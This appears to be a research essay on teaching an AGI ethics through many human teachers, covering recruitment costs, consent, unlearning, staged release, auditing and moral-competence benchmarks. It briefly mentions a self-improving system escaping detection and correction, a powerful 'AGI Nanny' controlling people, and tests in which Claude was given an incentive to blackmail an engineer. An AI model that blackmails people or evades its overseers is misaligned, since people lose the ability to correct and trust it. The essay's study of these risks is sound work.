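| All | 90% |

The percentages are made up, but they show that occasional checks do little good unless people can tell which revisions are dangerous. Checking every revision takes a lot of human time, and it becomes impossible if the system revises itself thousands of times a day or in ways reviewers can't understand.

Bugaj and Goertzel recommend starting with a version of the system that has a fixed limit on its intelligence, and say that only a "truly irresponsible" team would skip this step. People could keep teaching the full system if it then improved slowly, but if it improved very quickly, they would have no chance to correct it, and the outcome would depend entirely on the values it had at the start. The limited version is a sensible precaution, but it can't show how the system will behave once it can escape detection.

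In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt thought AGI research was moving too slowly to outpace work on AGI ethics. They wanted serious development to begin early, because better computers and programming tools would let the same ideas produce working systems faster in ten or twenty years. By their reasoning, the opportunity to develop AGI slowly has been shrinking since then.

Ethical teaching has already lagged behind capability in Anthropic's models, which learned to use tools while nearly all their training in good behaviour still took place in chats. The company found the problem and corrected it in later models, roughly the cycle of building and revising that Goertzel and Pitt hoped for. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that capability training is changing rapidly, and that developers can't assume the usual training in good behaviour will carry over to new tasks as well as before.

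Goertzel and Pitt argue that governments are unlikely to ban AGI research, because if one country held back, others would speed up to gain an advantage. The same argument applies to a developer whose system stops to consult people before each change, since a rival could skip the consultation and move ahead. Goertzel and Pitt hope that a community of AGIs with similar ethics would correct any member that went wrong, but they admit the community might be unable to stop a member that improved very suddenly.

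Goertzel and Pitt also consider an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to stop anyone from building more advanced AGI until people understood the ethics better. It would not be inclined to rewrite itself, so its values might be easier to keep stable. But it would need great power over people from the start, and Goertzel and Pitt don't know how it could acquire that power ethically, or what would happen if it behaved unexpectedly.

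## How would such contact be organised and tested?

Nobody appears to have run a programme in which a large and varied public teaches an AI system ethics and researchers then check what it learned. Organisers would have to recruit teachers, get their consent, introduce the system to them in stages, train it on their lessons, test it, and decide whether to release it. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, so we can estimate the costs and identify the difficulties.

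### Recruiting teachers

Pollsters' arithmetic gives the minimum numbers. Suppose n people chosen at random answer a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split. In 95 samples out of 100, the result will be within this distance of the true share:

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

| People | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points |
| 300 | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points |

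A survey of 1,000 people can measure the opinion of a whole country to within about 3 points. But a group that forms 2 per cent of the country supplies only about 20 of those people. If 10 of the 20 approve of something, the group's real approval could be anywhere from 28 to 72 per cent. To measure 50 such groups as precisely as the whole country, the organisers would need 1,000 people from each, or 50,000 in total. They would need fewer if the groups overlapped, since one person can count as both a Catholic and a farmer, but they would then know little about Catholic farmers in particular.

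For smaller groups, finding people is harder than paying them. A random sample would have to reach a million people to include 1,000 from a group that forms 0.1 per cent of the population. In practice the organisers would recruit through a mosque, a union or a patients' association, which gives those bodies some influence over who takes part. The formula assumes random selection, so it would no longer apply, and adding more volunteers doesn't correct for how volunteers differ from the rest of their group. Even paid panels have this problem. Kirk and colleagues used at least 300 people for each of their census-matched samples because that was the smallest number for which the recruitment site guaranteed a representative sample. They still found some skew when they compared the results with recent census data.

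They paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average, so each person earned about £10.50. At that rate, 50,000 people would cost about £525,000. At the $28 to $90 an hour that raters earned for Community Alignment, the cost would be $1.6 million to $5.3 million. Neither figure includes translation, staff or recruitment fees, and both cover only one session. If the same people taught the system for an hour a week for a year, so that it could get to know them and follow a curriculum, the cost would be about £23 million at £9 an hour, or $73 million to $234 million at the Community Alignment rates. A large AI company could afford that, but few universities could.

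The organisers also need to make sure that the teachers are people. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 30 and 90 per cent of responses on online recruitment platforms may be compromised, and a study in which language models had helped with up to 45 per cent of survey submissions. The range is too wide to tell us much about any particular survey, but the paper also cites evidence that contamination of only 3 to 7 per cent can distort results. A system taught through such a platform could be learning largely from other language models. Checking identities would help, but people may be less frank about abortion or a family quarrel if the organisers know who they are.

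### What people have agreed to

A developer with millions of users might learn from their conversations instead of recruiting participants. The large companies' current terms often allow this. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations with individual users unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents training as each user's choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes Anthropic's change as a move from opt-in to opt-out consent. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) ties training to a setting called Keep Activity.

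| Company | How long it keeps consumer chats | What it can still use after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Certain data", for no stated period | The whole conversation, if the user rates an answer in it |
| Anthropic | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Feedback, and chats flagged by its safety systems |
| Google | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of the user's chats |

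Someone who has opted out can still hand over everything they said in a conversation by clicking thumbs-down on one bad answer. Google also keeps chats that its reviewers have read, even after the user deletes their activity, though it disconnects them from the user's account.

Companies can also use public conduct. Fortune (2025) reported that, from May that year, Meta would train its models on European users' public posts and comments, and on their conversations with its chatbot, unless they opted out. Meta excluded private WhatsApp messages. The posts and comments are a large record of how people treat one another, but people who posted years ago were not trying to teach a machine.

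These permissions are a poor basis for ethical teaching. A user who leaves a setting unchanged hasn't agreed to teach ethics, and can't see what lesson the developer drew from the conversation. The terms also affect which conversations are used. OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' conversations by default, and Anthropic's consumer terms don't cover its business services. If the night nurse uses a chatbot that her hospital pays for, the training data will probably omit the moral problems of her work, though it may include what she asks at home.

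The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one basis, and it has to be informed, specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Google mostly relies on another, its "legitimate interests" in improving its services, and tells users that they may have a right to object. A programme about ethics would constantly collect information about people's religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health and sex lives. The GDPR gives this information extra protection, so an organisation can't use it on the basis of legitimate interests alone and usually needs explicit consent or one of a few specific exceptions.

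The teacher also can't consent on behalf of the people they talk about. The woman who saw her sister's husband with someone else told a chatbot about his affair and her sister's pregnancy, and neither he nor her sister had agreed to that. Removing names may not protect them. Yun and colleagues cite research by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred sensitive facts about people from innocuous text nearly as well as humans, and far more cheaply.

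Asking for consent through a separate study with its own form would be better than relying on a line in the terms of service. People could decide separately whether their conversations may be used for training, reviewed by humans or shared with auditors. They could also see the lesson drawn from each conversation before the system learned it.

### Taking a lesson back

People may change their minds about contributing after the system has learned from them. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company stops using a person's stored chats in future training once they turn the setting off, but it doesn't remove them from training already under way or from models already trained. Anthropic also explains that a model doesn't store its training text like a database, which limits the company's ability to find information about a particular person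 when they ask to have it erased or corrected.

The only certain way to remove the influence of someone's data is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into, say, 50 parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. If one person leaves, they retrain only one model, which is 2 per cent of the work. But if 50 people leave, one from each part, they have to retrain every model, and the combined models usually perform worse than one model trained on all the data. Even full retraining might not remove all of a person's influence if other teachers had been reacting to behaviour that the system learned from that person.

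Another approach, differential privacy, limits each person's influence in advance. Training adds random noise so that including any one person's data can make any particular result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε is a number the developer chooses. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so it hardly matters whether any one person took part. This protects people's privacy, but it also means the system can't learn much from someone who is the only one to notice an injustice. Twenty people who make the same complaint could together make a result up to e², or about 7, times as likely. A developer who chooses ε therefore also decides how many people have to object before the system can learn from their complaint.

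The organisers should tell people before they start that they can withdraw a lesson freely until a stated date, but only partly after it. Training in monthly batches would give people time to withdraw.

### Stages

The organisers could widen the system's contact with people before giving it much power to act, in stages such as these:

| Stage | Teachers | What the system can do | What it must show before moving on |
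|---|---|---|---|
| Private trial | 200 recruits | Talk, without learning between sessions | It doesn't manipulate or distress people |
| Taught in batches | 50,000 recruits | Talk, and learn once a month after checks | Each batch improves tests the teachers haven't seen |
| Shared game world | The same people, meeting one another | Act where nobody can lose anything real | It treats strangers as well as its regular teachers |
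| Limited release | Some of the public, chosen at random | Do real tasks that people can undo | It behaves as well as it did in the game |

The developers would filter each batch and keep a copy of the system from before it. The game world is close to what Goertzel and Pitt had in mind, except that they would have taught the system there from the start. Choosing people at random for the limited release leaves the others as a comparison group that the system has not influenced.

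A wider release would follow only if the limited one went well, and it would have to be gradual.

### Who runs it, and who checks?

The developer has to do the training, but it shouldn't also choose the teachers and write the tests, because it would then be judging its own work. Its staff may also have different priorities from the public. In a survey by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Yun and colleagues, people who work on AI rated the values of responsible AI as less important overall than other people did. The people working on AI put more emphasis on fairness, while the general public prioritised safety, privacy and performance.

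PRISM suggests one way to divide the work. Some of its authors worked for AI companies, but researchers from the University of Oxford led the ethics approval, data collection and analysis. In a programme to teach an AGI, an independent body could recruit the teachers and keep some test questions secret from the developer. It would also need the power to stop a release, or its findings would only be advice. Choosing who appoints this body raises the same question as choosing whose values count.

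Auditors would need to trace a lesson from the teacher's words, through any editing and filtering, to a change in the system's behaviour. The public can't do this with today's products. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of frontier developers' privacy policies, found that all the companies collected chats for training by default, but that the policies gave no details of how the companies stored and processed the chats or whether they used all of them. To follow every step, auditors would have to read private conversations, so the consent form should mention the auditors' access, and the auditors should work on the organisers' computers without taking copies.

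### What counts as having learned

A programme needs a test that a system can't pass just by predicting what most people say. Delphi's high score, for example, could not have revealed an error its crowd shared. A system can also reach a correct verdict by relying on an irrelevant cue, such as the word "bomb", and it will then misjudge a harmless case that contains the same cue.

In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where a co-author works, they think competence is probably the best evidence that a system, such as one that decides who receives an organ transplant, will behave well across many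 cases. One difficulty they describe, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is that many moral and non-moral considerations interact, and a system also has to recognise which ones are irrelevant.

A tester can look for this by changing one detail at a time. In the sister's case:

| Added detail | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|
| The sister has just painted her front door blue | No |
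| She is eight months pregnant and has asked for a few quiet weeks | Probably, at least about when to tell her |
| She and the man divorced last year | Yes |

A system that always advised telling the sister would pass the first test but fail the others, while one that changed its advice whenever a case got longer would fail the first. Testers therefore need to include both changes that should alter the advice and changes that should not. They also need people from different communities to agree beforehand on which details matter, since a detail that is irrelevant in one culture may be decisive in another.

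### Results for recent models

Researchers disagree about how well language models do on tests like these. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) divides moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. When the researchers mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

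Kilov and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results. They gave eight models 1,000 short cases and asked for a list of the morally relevant features in each. They then asked again after adding a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. Software measured how similar in meaning the two lists were. Lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.61, while lists for the same case, with and without the distraction, averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. A much smaller model scored close to or below 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

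This is a fairly low bar, because a list of ten features could lose the most important one and still look very similar. A model that gave the same vague list for every version of a case would score perfectly, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also wrote the cases, all in English. Kilov and colleagues didn't ask the models for verdicts. Shaw and colleagues, who first used the emotional stories, found that such distractions could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. Both results could be true if a model identifies the same considerations but weighs them differently after reading something sad.

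For a test called MoReBench, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and the test scored models on how many of these points their written analyses covered. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked the models to write the lists themselves.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered in a written analysis | Covered when the model wrote a list |
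|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (very small) | 54% | 81% |

They conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the test's rule that points should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. But the very small model wrote lists nearly as well as the large ones, so this part of the test mostly measures knowledge that models easily gain from pretraining. The large models did better when they had to turn that knowledge into an analysis. A language model did the scoring in both cases. Lazar also co-wrote both studies led by Kilov, so the sceptical and optimistic papers are less independent than they look.

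*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested whether 22 models respond to context as people do. It compared the models with a human survey while varying the consequences of an action, the emotional content of the case and how close the people in it were to each other. Nearly all the models changed their judgements significantly, but those that agreed with people about the original cases didn't necessarily change them in the way people did. Matching the majority on a fixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence about what a system will do when the circumstances change.

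All these tests use text, and a system can know what matters without acting on it. Zhu and Lazar mention one test of social norms that uses first-person video, on which models still did far worse than people. A programme for an AGI would also need tests like the ones that gave Claude an incentive to blackmail an engineer, preferably ones that the system couldn't recognise as tests.

### The missing experiment

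None of this shows whether many teachers are better than a few. The closest evidence, Jin and colleagues' comparison of a few users with many, didn't test ethics. A better experiment would give copies of one pretrained model the same number of lessons from different teachers. A lesson could be a short conversation about a moral problem in which the teacher gives a judgement and the reasons for it.

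| Version | Teachers | Who they are | Lessons from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 | A careful professional team | 1,000 |
| Few, similar | 12 | Members of one population | 1,000 |
| Few, varied | 12 | One from each of 12 populations | 1,000 |
| Many, similar | 1,200 | Members of one population | 10 |
| Many, varied | 1,200 | 100 from each of 12 populations | 10 |

Every version gets 12,000 lessons. One more copy should get none, to show what it had already learned in pretraining. Another could learn from 12,000 lessons that a language model writes from a company's principles, since Anthropic got good results that way at little cost.

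In the first round, every version should cover the same 12,000 situations, so that only the teachers differ. In the second, the teachers would bring problems from their own lives. If having many varied teachers helped only in the second round, the benefit would come from the cases they know about rather than from how they judge them.

The researchers should repeat the whole experiment about ten times with new teachers, because a group of 12 can easily include one unusually wise or stubborn person. Each repeat should draw the similar groups from a different population. If a lesson takes six minutes, each version needs 1,200 hours of teaching, and ten repeats of the five versions need 60,000. The teaching would cost £540,000 at PRISM's rate or $1.7 million to $5.4 million at Community Alignment's, plus training and testing.

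Most importantly, the researchers should recruit no teachers from several populations for any version, and should leave several kinds of situation out of the lessons, such as funerals or tasks that involve using someone's email. People from the excluded populations would then read the systems' answers without knowing which version produced them, and judge whether each answer took account of what mattered and described their side fairly. Reliably detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent approval would take about 390 judges for each version in each population, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,560. The researchers should also change details in the cases, tempt the systems to misbehave, and repeat the tests after further training on unrelated tasks.

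Approval from a left-out population can also be wrong, so some test cases should involve a practice that most of its members accept but that a minority of them say harms them. The system would pass if it noticed the harm and could state the minority's objection, even if most of the judges disliked its answer.

The researchers should publish their predictions beforehand, because almost any result could otherwise pass for a success.

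| Result on left-out people and situations | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Many varied teachers clearly do best | The proposal is right, at least for this kind of system |
| A few varied teachers do as well | Variety matters, and a small, well-chosen panel is enough |
| Many similar teachers do as well | Numbers help, and recruiting widely adds little |
| Developers or model-written lessons do as well | Wide contact may add legitimacy, but doesn't improve judgement |
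| Many varied teachers do best only for groups that taught | The system learned those groups' preferences and can't extend them to others |

The first result would support the proposal only if the advantage were larger than the differences between repeats and appeared in what the systems did as well as what they said. The fourth result would count most heavily against the proposal, since a small team would be cheaper and easier to hold responsible.

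Researchers should also run the experiment on models of several sizes. If the advantage of having many varied teachers grew with model size, that would be some reason to expect it in an AGI. If the advantage shrank towards zero because larger models had already learned the same lessons from text, supporters would need another reason to think an AGI would benefit from contact with many people.
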